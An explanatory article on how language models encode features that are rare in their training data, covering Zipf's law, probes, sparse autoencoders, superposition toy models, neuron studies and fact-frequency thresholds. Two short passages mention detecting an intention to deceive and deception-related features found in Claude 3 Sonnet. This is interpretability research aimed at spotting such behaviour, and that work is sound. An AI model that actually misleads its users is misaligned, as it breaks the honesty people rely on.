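# How Language Models Represent and Reveal Features That Are Rare in Their Training Data

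## What is a rare feature, and in which data is it rare?

A rare feature is a property of text that a language model encodes internally but that appears in very little of a given dataset. Most distinct things in a large corpus are rare, and some features that researchers most want to detect inside a model, such as an intention to deceive, may hardly ever occur in their data.

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next *token*, or piece of text. A common word is usually one token, while an uncommon word is often several. At every layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many researchers use for this kind of work, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation (*Shaped SAEs*, 2026).

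A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, such as "this text is about thulium". Thulium is element 69, a metal few people write about. For the model to continue a sentence about thulium differently from the same sentence about tin, its activations have to differ somewhere. The usual hypothesis is *linear representation*, which holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that activations lie further along the thulium direction when the text is about thulium. The term also covers relations, such as a single linear map from the activation for an element's name to the activation for its chemical symbol. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from this hypothesis and from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has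 dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Both are still hypotheses, and finding a clear direction for a common concept does not guarantee that thulium has one.

### How much of language is rare

Under Zipf's law, the nth most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Exact proportionality would give 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and", so the law is only approximate even for the most common words.

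*Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (2019) shows that in a text that follows Zipf's law perfectly, about 1/n of the distinct words occur n or more times. Half therefore occur exactly once and a sixth exactly twice, while only one in ten occurs at least ten times and one in a hundred at least a hundred times. Real texts come close to this. *Application of a Quantum Ensemble Model to Linguistic Analysis* (2010) gives the share of distinct words that occur only once in large texts as 40 to 60 per cent, falling only slightly as the text gets longer. In the Brown Corpus, about half of the roughly 50,000 distinct words occur only once, and together they make up about 2.5% of the running text. A model can therefore score well on an average over tokens while doing badly on most distinct words.

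The rarest words are even rarer than Zipf's law predicts. According to *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws*, among very infrequent words, frequency falls as a power of rank with an exponent larger than two, so a word whose rank number is ten times larger is more than a hundred times less frequent. *Adam's Law* (2026) also notes that Zipf's law fits most of a language model's token vocabulary but not the rarest tokens. Extrapolating from common words therefore overestimates how often rare ones appear.

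Researchers also put the start of the tail at very different frequencies, so two papers on "rare words" may not be about the same thing. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) loosely defines the tail as words that occur fewer than ten times per million. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) uses a logarithmic scale on which 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each further point means ten times as many. Its rarest group runs from 1.2 to 2.2, or roughly 16 to 160 occurrences per billion words. A concept that occurs once per billion words is at zero on that scale, ten thousand times below the *LongTail-Swap* threshold.

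### Kinds of rare thing

**Words and tokens.** A rare word need not contain a rare token. If the tokenizer splits "thulium" into fragments that also appear in common words, the model has seen each fragment many times but has rarely seen them in that order. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), lists this fragmentation among the reasons models handle rare names poorly. Fragmentation may sometimes help, though. Algayres and colleagues tested 16 small models, trained on 10 or 100 million words, with sentences that had been made nonsensical by swapping two words of equal frequency. Accuracy on this test of meaning fell by about 30 percentage points from the most frequent words to the rarest, but stayed above chance even for words that occurred once in the training text. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the fragments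 carry some of the meaning.

**Entities and facts.** Thulium is an entity; that Per Teodor Cleve discovered it in 1879 is a fact about it. A fact can be much rarer than its parts, since "Cleve" and "thulium" each appear in plenty of places where the other does not. Badhe and colleagues sort this sort of knowledge by the reason it is scarce: the language or dialect is little written, the culture is little represented online, the field is specialised, or the event is too recent or too long forgotten. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient. One of their examples is a medical benchmark on which open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases present, even with the relevant signs in the prompt. (A disease that few patients have may still fill a good many journal pages, so rarity in the clinic and rarity in text are separate matters.)

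**Grammatical constructions.** *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) extracts 40,688 constructions from English text, and their frequencies also follow Zipf's law. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the pattern in "a beautiful five days", which they found 2,448 times in a 100-million-token corpus, or in about 0.02% of utterances. Models trained on that corpus preferred the correct form to all four corrupted versions about 70% of the time. When the researchers removed every instance they had detected and trained again, accuracy was still 47%, while chance would give 6.25%. They traced part of this to more common related constructions, such as "a few days is all we need", so a construction's count can understate the evidence a model has had for it.

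Counting a string can also overstate how common a feature is. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) found the string "never mind" about 800 times per billion tokens in the Pile, a widely used training corpus. But when they read 100 instances from a different corpus, only 31 were the construction they were looking for ("he can't walk, never mind run"), and the rest were the ordinary phrase.

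Experiments also distinguish rare words from rare grammar. White and Arase rebuilt a standard grammar test with words of different frequencies and found that every model gave steadily lower probability to sentences with rarer words. But the models preferred the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one almost as often, with the base models' accuracy only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower for the rarest words than for common ones. Accuracy fell mostly on contrasts that depend on the particular word, such as whether a given verb can be used in the passive.

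**Behaviours and intentions** are properties of what the model is doing, so you can't learn much about how common they are by counting words. Novels, court reports and news stories are full of lying, so a feature for "this text is about lying" is common, but a feature for "I am now misleading the user", if a model has one, could be extremely rare. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

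### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers find features mostly with two tools, probes and sparse autoencoders. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a concept that someone has labelled. To build one for thulium, a researcher collects some sentences about thulium and some that are not, runs the model on all of them, and records an activation x for each, often the one at the last token. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a number b so that w·x + b is high for the thulium sentences and low for the others. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a linear form, though the model may not use it. The researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as the main difference between the two tools. They argue that simple baselines such as probes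 are better for acting on concepts one can already name, while sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody specified.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. The units are its *latents*, and the hope is that each latent will match one feature. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which blurs the difference between what the model encodes and what the tool has found.) In the basic design that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, with E and D for the two weight matrices and b and c for the offsets, the parts are:

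- encoder: h = ReLU(E x + b)
- decoder: x̂ = D h + c
- loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector h with one entry per latent. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most latents can be off. The decoder adds up the columns of D, each weighted by its latent's value in h, to give the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of h times a constant λ, so every active latent increases the loss. Training could lower this penalty without making h sparser, by shrinking h and enlarging D to compensate. To prevent this, Karvonen and colleagues hold the columns of D to a fixed length, and Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

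Training minimises this loss averaged over the text the researcher supplies. If that text never mentions thulium, a thulium latent would not reduce the loss, so training does not push the SAE to form one, however well the model itself encodes thulium.

### Three frequencies

A concept can be rare in one dataset and common in another, so calling it rare requires naming the dataset. Its frequency in the model's training text affects whether the model encodes it at all. Its frequency in the data used to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects whether that tool can detect it. Its *prevalence* is its share of the cases in the data on which someone tests or uses the detector.

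Templeton and colleagues studied which chemical elements had a matching latent in an SAE, but could not separate the effect of an element's frequency in the SAE's training data from that of its frequency in the model's. Elements that came up often in a proxy for the SAE's training data almost always had a matching latent, and rare or absent elements did not. But the SAE's training mixture closely resembled the model's own, so either frequency could have been responsible. Claude 3 Sonnet may have had no clear direction for the obscure elements, or it may have had one that the SAE saw too few examples to find. Training the SAE on more text about chemistry could help only in the second case.

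A feature can appear far more often in a language model's training data than in the data used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on that model. Suppose a corpus mentions thulium once per billion tokens. If the language model is trained on 2 trillion tokens from that corpus, its training data will contain about 2,000 mentions of thulium. If the SAE is trained on 500 million tokens from the same corpus, its training data will contain 0.5 mentions on average.

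Both sizes are realistic. For language models, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives token totals for two open corpora, the Pile and Dolma v1.7, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives them for RedPajama and Nemotron-CC. The first paper lists 383 billion tokens for the Pile and the second lists 300 billion, since totals depend on how text is split into tokens. For the tools, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE for Gemma 2-2B trained on about 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia plus text in other languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) used 300 million tokens of web text to train its SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and *Shaped SAEs* used 28.7 million tokens.

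| Data | Tokens | Expected mentions at one per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC (model) | 7 trillion | 7,000 |
| Dolma v1.7 (model) | 2.6 trillion | 2,600 |
| RedPajama (model) | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| The Pile (model) | 383 billion | 383 |
| Wikipedia, English part (SAE) | 500 million | 0.5 |
| OpenWebText (SAE) | 300 million | 0.3 |
| The Pile, small sample (SAE) | 28.7 million | 0.03 |

With an average of half a mention, most such SAEs would have no examples of the word in their training data. If mentions were independent, the chance of finding none would be e^(−0.5), about 61%, in 500 million tokens and 97% in 28.7 million. In practice mentions cluster, because a page about thulium repeats the name. At the same average rate, clustering makes it more likely that the data contains no mentions, and that any mentions it does contain are several sentences from one article.

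The same arithmetic affects which latents count as working. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that was active on every mention of thulium and nowhere else would be called dead in about 99 of 100 such samples, because thulium is mentioned only once in a billion tokens.

The rate may differ between the two datasets. An encyclopedia has an article on every element, so it probably mentions thulium more often per token than the web does. The count is also approximate. Templeton and colleagues searched for each element's name with a space on either side, which for "lead" matches many sentences that have nothing to do with metal. The search also misses thulium when a text calls it "element 69", though the feature may well be active there.

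A researcher who trains a probe chooses how often the feature appears in the probe's training data. If the training set has 200 thulium sentences and 200 others, thulium appears in half of it, whatever its frequency in the model's corpus. Thulium's prevalence where the probe is used can differ from both frequencies. It might be one in fifty among questions to a supplier of rare-earth metals, and one in several million among messages to a general chatbot. At the lower prevalence, even a low false positive rate (the share of negatives that the probe flags) would make nearly every alarm false.

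## Why would a network spend capacity on something it rarely sees?

Training adjusts a language model to lower its average error over all of its training text. A word that appears once per billion tokens contributes almost nothing to that average, so a network with limited capacity gains little by representing it. The best-known reason a network might still do so is that features which are seldom active can share dimensions with other features while adding very little error. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, demonstrates this in a network small enough to inspect completely.

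The input to the toy network is a list f of d feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses f into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild f from it:

- compression: h = W f
- reconstruction: f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)
- loss: each feature's squared error times its importance, added up over the features

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Since m dimensions have room for only m directions at right angles, a network with more features than dimensions must either leave some out, by setting their columns to zero, or let directions overlap. Overlap causes *interference*, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up part of whatever is active along the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the model's assumptions: concepts occur sparsely, they far outnumber the neurons, and some matter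 more than others. Language, with its long tail, seems to fit all three.

When the features were dense, meaning active most of the time, a network with two dimensions used one dimension for each of the two most important features and stored nothing else. Networks trained on sparser features stored more features than they had dimensions, with the features' directions arranged in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons.

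### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see in the smallest possible case, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, work out for two equally frequent features. The same steps work when one is much rarer. Suppose a common feature is active with probability p₁ and a rare one with probability p₂, independently, and each has the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The network has a single dimension. It stores the common feature as +1 and the rare one as −1, so h = f₁ − f₂, and it reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.001, there are four cases:

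| Common feature | Rare feature | Probability | h | Readouts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.8991 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.0999 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0.0009 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.0001 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

When only the common feature is active, the readout for the rare one is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. That happens with probability p₁p₂ and adds a loss of 1 for each feature, so the average loss from sharing is 2p₁p₂. If the network instead gives the dimension to the common feature alone and always outputs zero for the rare one, the average loss is p₂. (Always outputting the rare feature's average would give p₂(1 − p₂), which is almost the same.) In this example, the average loss is 0.0002 with sharing and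 0.001 when the rare feature is dropped.

Sharing gives a lower loss when 2p₁p₂ < p₂, which simplifies to p₁ < 1/2. The common feature must be active less than half the time, but the other feature can be arbitrarily rare. However, sharing reduces the loss by p₂(1 − 2p₁), which is proportional to p₂. This reduction is 0.0008 in the example, and a million times smaller for a feature that is active once in a billion tokens. The best solution still includes the rare feature, but training pushes the weights towards it only very weakly, and anything else that acts on them could have a stronger effect.

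The readout misses the common feature in 0.1% of the cases where it is active and the rare one in 10%, because the common feature is active in a much larger share of the rare feature's cases than the reverse. If the two are not independent, sharing a dimension is better than dropping the rare feature only when the common feature is active in less than half of the cases where the rare one is. A thulium feature could therefore share a dimension with "this text is in French", but sharing with "this text is about chemistry" would be worse than dropping it, since nearly every mention of thulium would activate both.

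A linear regression can miss a rare feature stored this way. A straight line fitted to predict the feature's value from h explains about 1% of its variance, because nearly all the variation in h comes from the common feature. The ReLU readout explains 90%. Shi and colleagues find a similar gap when the features are equally frequent, where the best linear fit explains exactly half the variance, and conclude that a low linear score does not show that a feature is missing. A probe that only classifies whether the rare feature is present does better than the regression. Flagging cases where h is below −0.5 finds 90% of the rare cases with no false alarms.

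In wider layers, the main limit on storage is the number of features active at the same time. Suppose at most k of d features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that the width must grow roughly with k², but only with the logarithm of d, for one fixed linear map to read back every such combination. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of h need a width of only about k·log(d/k). Either way, adding many features that almost never occur requires little extra width, provided that the directions suit the decoder.

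But storing a feature takes less capacity than computing it. A network has to work out from the surrounding text that a sentence is about thulium, and then use the result. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to more features than it had neurons. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers raised the error to a higher power, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread its error almost evenly over all the features. So the two-feature result may be too optimistic for features that need neurons of their own, and whether a network spends capacity on a rare feature depends partly on the loss function.

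### Left out, or stored with overlap

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how loss changes with network width. It used almost the same toy model, with up to 10,240 features. Each input had one active feature on average, and each active feature had a random size between 0 and 2. The frequency of the ith feature fell with its rank. In the main experiments it was proportional to 1/i^α, where α = 1 corresponds to Zipf's law.

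They controlled how much the vectors overlapped through *weight decay*, a training setting that normally shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features, roughly as many as it had dimensions, and the vectors of the others shrank to almost nothing. They call this weak superposition. When they reversed the setting so that it pulled every feature's vector towards length 1, nearly all the features got a vector and the vectors overlapped, which they call strong superposition.

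Training pushes networks only weakly to store rare features. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss, so storing rare features was the better solution. Yet ordinary weight decay was enough to keep networks from storing them.

Under weak superposition, the loss is close to the total frequency of the features left out, times 4/3 (the average squared size of an active feature). This loss falls slowly as the network stores more features. If 1,000 features follow Zipf's law exactly, a network that stores the 10 most frequent leaves out 61% of all feature activations, and one that stores the top 100 still leaves out 31%. A rare feature is either stored fully or not at all. If its rank is beyond the cut-off, the network's activations contain no trace of it, so no probe or sparse autoencoder could find it.

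Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions instead. Well-spread directions in m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m, and the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, so a network ten times as wide has about a tenth of the loss. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a typical overlap would be about 1/48, and an active feature would add about 2% of its value to another feature's readout. The 1/m rule held for different frequency distributions and failed only when frequencies fell very steeply, with α above about 1.5.

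Strong superposition doesn't represent all features equally well, though. Liu and colleagues found that the most frequent features had vectors longer than 1 that overlapped nearly as little as geometry allows, while rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. In a model of width m, the well-separated group contained about m²/2 features, so doubling the width would quadruple the group. At a width of 2,304, it would contain about 2.65 million features, if the toy model's result carries over. For features outside the group, the overlaps can be large and may not shrink as the network gets wider, so a rare feature may stay noisy even as the average loss improves.

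Liu and colleagues studied real language models from four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the *language-model head*, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. The mean squared overlap between its rows fell roughly as 1/m. When they fitted the models' loss as a power of width, the exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, for which weak superposition predicts an exponent near zero, so the fit favours strong superposition.

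Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the head, not the intermediate layers, and that a matching exponent doesn't establish that interference causes the loss. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. Liu and colleagues say that they have not solved the toy model mathematically and don't know why language models end up in strong superposition without a reversed weight decay.

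The argument has another gap for rare features, because the head has a row for every token but not necessarily for every concept. A tokenizer may split "thulium" into common fragments, for example, leaving the concept without a row of its own. The loss is also an average over tokens, so frequent tokens could produce the fitted exponent regardless of how the model handles rare ones.

### Skills in order of frequency

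An older account, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), implies a sharper cut-off. It proposes that a network learns discrete chunks of knowledge, or *quanta*, in order of how often each is useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss, because each further chunk is useful on fewer tokens than the one before. Michaud, Liu and colleagues checked this on toy datasets, then used the gradients of language models to sort the models' behaviour into skills. They found, tentatively, that the frequencies of those skills roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

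*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud also co-wrote, spells out the assumption that learning a skill takes time proportional to 1/p, where p is how often the skill comes up. If a skill needed once in a thousand examples takes 10,000 steps to learn, one needed once in a million would take 10 million, and a shorter training run would end before the model learned it. This fits the two-feature calculation, where the gain from storing a feature was also proportional to its frequency.

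According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. It also gives an exponent of zero for model size when α is 1, which clearly disagrees with observation. Liu and colleagues group the model with the weak regime because it gives the same results.

The two accounts may describe different parts of a network. Liu and colleagues suggest that skills belong mostly to the middle layers, while the embedding matrix and the head mostly represent tokens. A model could then have a usable direction for a rare name without having learned any fact about the thing it names. Neither account predicts how many occurrences a model needs to learn such a fact, so that number has to be measured.

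### Do individual neurons mix concepts?

The hidden units inside a language model's MLP blocks are called *neurons*, and each produces a single number per token. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have long used this as evidence for superposition. The evidence is indirect, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron. If you rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions still don't overlap. Random initialisation can also make neurons polysemantic, even in a network with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

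Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. They called two neurons a match, or "Rosetta neurons", if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. The number of matches grew as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons had three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had few matches and didn't show this trend.

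The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, judging by the available proxies. In language models, the proxy was how strongly a neuron's output concentrated on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest.

Dravid and colleagues built a model to explain this, in which features compete for a limited number of clean neurons. The importance of the feature with rank r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, and making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. The best allocation isolates features up to a cut-off rank and leaves the rest mixed. The cut-off rank grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons, so with β = 2, a network needs a hundred times as many neurons to isolate features ten times further down the ranking.

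If that is right, a rare feature is likely to stay mixed even in a large model. But the researchers derived this result mathematically and did not measure the frequency of individual features or check which ones stayed mixed. Importance in their model also depends on how much a feature helps prediction, so a rare feature that determines the next token could rank above a common one that hardly helps.

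Some direct evidence suggests that size helps with less common material. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics accounted for more of the matched neurons' strongest activations, relative to their share of the data. All the Pythia models had the same training mixture and number of tokens, so extra exposure can't explain the shift. One neuron picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98. But JavaScript is far more common than thulium. The 10 million tokens used for matching most likely didn't mention thulium, so the method had practically no chance of finding a thulium neuron.

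*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the view that neurons typically mix unrelated features. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how you count weak activations and what you regard as one job. He thinks much apparent mixing comes from neurons expanding to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

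Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into several more specific neurons in larger models. In the toy models, a rare feature is either dropped or shares capacity with something unrelated. Being merged into a broader concept would be a third possibility. A small language model might have a neuron for obscure metals that responds to thulium, but nothing that distinguishes thulium from its neighbours in the periodic table.

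The 90% figure doesn't rule out superposition of rare features. If the shared dimension in the two-feature example were a neuron, its positive pole would respond to one feature and its negative pole to the other, so both would be classified as clean in a count by poles. Similarly, a pole that responds to boats ten thousand times for every response to thulium still has one main function.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more detailed measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many separate MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The paper also reports that a judge model, given short descriptions of neurons, could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with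 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders are.

A small rise in average loss can include a lot of damage to predictions of rare words. If every token started with the same loss, doubling it on 2.9% of tokens would raise the average by exactly 2.9%. Words that occur only once make up less than 2.9% of the text in the Brown Corpus. Nothing suggests that the damage fell on rare words, but the average can't rule that out. Tigges and colleagues also concentrate on strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode. A search among a neuron's most typical activations could miss a minor function like this.

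*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This complicates the idea that a few clean neurons explain each prediction, but it is little evidence about whether any one neuron is clean. A labelling study to test the 90% claim itself is still to come. Like the original test, the reply also relies on average loss, which is a weak measure for judging rare features.

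*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and still contribute one thing. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so something else in the model has to distinguish the two Johns.

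They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A rare fact may then need no neuron of its own, since a combination of neurons for more common things could carry it. Their 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, so it can't show how a neuron behaves on inputs too rare to enter the sample. (Whether models also set neurons aside for rare tokens is a separate matter.)

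Both sides may be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, where interference would be too noisy and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. She bases this expectation partly on her work with toy models. It would fit both Liu and colleagues' measurements of the matrix that reads the residual stream and the evidence that most neurons are fairly clean. Thulium could then have its own direction in the residual stream but no neuron to itself, and even a thorough audit of the neurons would not reveal that direction.

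## How often must something appear before a model represents it well?

The most direct measurements so far concern facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two terms of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared together in a model's training text. They then measured how well a single linear map inside the model led from one to the other. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the map was consistently good once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. How to interpret that number depends on how they defined the map and what they averaged over.

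### A linear map from subject to object

Suppose a model reads "Miles Davis plays the". In a middle layer it has an activation s for the subject, Miles Davis. Some layers later it has an activation o at the last word of the prompt, and from o it predicts the object, "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s with a nonlinear function, F(s). A *linear relational embedding* replaces this function with Ws + b, using the same matrix W and vector b for every musician. If the replacement works, the relation "plays the instrument" has a linear representation in the model.

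*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. W and b come from calculus, with no separate training. Close to any point, a smooth function nearly coincides with its tangent. The tangent to x² at x = 3 is 6x − 9, which gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. Further away, at x = 6, it gives 27 instead of 36. For a network, the slope of the tangent is a matrix called the Jacobian, J, which records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The method computes J for several example subjects and averages the tangents:

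- W = average of Jᵢ
- b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

Merullo and colleagues used eight examples per relation. The averaged slope tends to be too small, so they multiplied W by a constant chosen for each relation. For some relations, the approximation holds for nearly all subjects, not only those that resemble the eight examples. It hardly matters whether the model answers the eight examples correctly, so they could use the same eight for every model and every stage of training.

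The researchers scored each map in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which Ws + b leads to the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. *Causality* is the share of edits made using the map that change the model's answer to the intended one. For example, to switch Miles Davis from trumpet to guitar, they run W in reverse to find the change in s that should move o from "trumpet" to "guitar", then add that change to s and run the rest of the model. They relied mostly on causality because a barely trained model may give the same answer for every subject, and a map that always gave that answer would be perfectly faithful.

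Some relations are much more linear than others. In the 2023 experiments, the approximation worked for over 80% of countries' largest cities but under 30% of stars' constellations. A model can also recall facts for which nobody has found a linear map. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness for that relation.

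### Counting pairs through training

Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations from the earlier study, with 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. They dropped one relation from the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The OLMo models' training data is public and its order is known, so the researchers could rebuild every training batch and count the sequences that contained both terms of a pair. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 processors. They fitted the maps at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. They didn't have GPT-J's training batches, so for that model they counted documents in the Pile that contained both terms.

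In the OLMo models, a relation's average subject-object co-occurrence count correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count and 0.59 for the object's. Training on text that mentions Miles Davis and trumpets together seems to help more than training on many separate mentions of each.

The researchers treated a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfect, and looked for the average count above which relations reached it:

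| Model | Average co-occurrences needed | Same count per billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 | 0.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 | 5 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 | 2 |

The last column assumes 2 trillion tokens for the OLMo models and 383 billion for the Pile. The threshold applied at every stage of training. Relations that passed it within the first 41 billion tokens were very likely to have good maps by then. The two larger models needed fewer co-occurrences than OLMo-1B, but Merullo and colleagues had just three models to compare, so they say only that size may matter.

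Below the threshold, the results are mixed. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, while the linear map's causality was 44%. Causality could also exceed accuracy during training. For dishes and their countries of origin, causality was 65% at one point, while accuracy was only 42%. By the end of training, the two scores were within 11 percentage points of each other on average.

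The relationship is strong enough to estimate how often a term appeared in the training text from how well the linear maps work for it. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this and tested it on relations it had not seen. For objects, such as "trumpet", about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. A regression that used only the model's accuracy and its probabilities for correct answers did about 30 percentage points worse, hardly better than guessing.

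A regression fitted on OLMo-7B also worked on GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. A regression fitted on GPT-J did only slightly better than guessing the average on OLMo-7B, 49% against 41%. When estimating how often a subject and an object occur together, the regression did better than guessing the average on GPT-J (76% against 57%), but not noticeably better on OLMo-7B (68% against 67%).

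Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. For Boötes, the constellation that contains Arcturus, it estimated 974,550, while the true count was 2,817. The method might help distinguish common from very common well-known names in a closed training set, but it does poorly on low-frequency relations such as the constellations, so it is least useful for studying rare items.

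### What the thresholds leave open

The thresholds apply to whole relations, so they don't show how often one particular fact must appear. Suppose a relation has 100 pairs, and one appears 100,000 times while the other 99 appear ten times each. The average is about 1,010, which would pass the OLMo-7B threshold even though nearly all of the relation's facts are rare. A relation's map may therefore be good mostly because of the common pairs, and it may or may not help with a rare subject.

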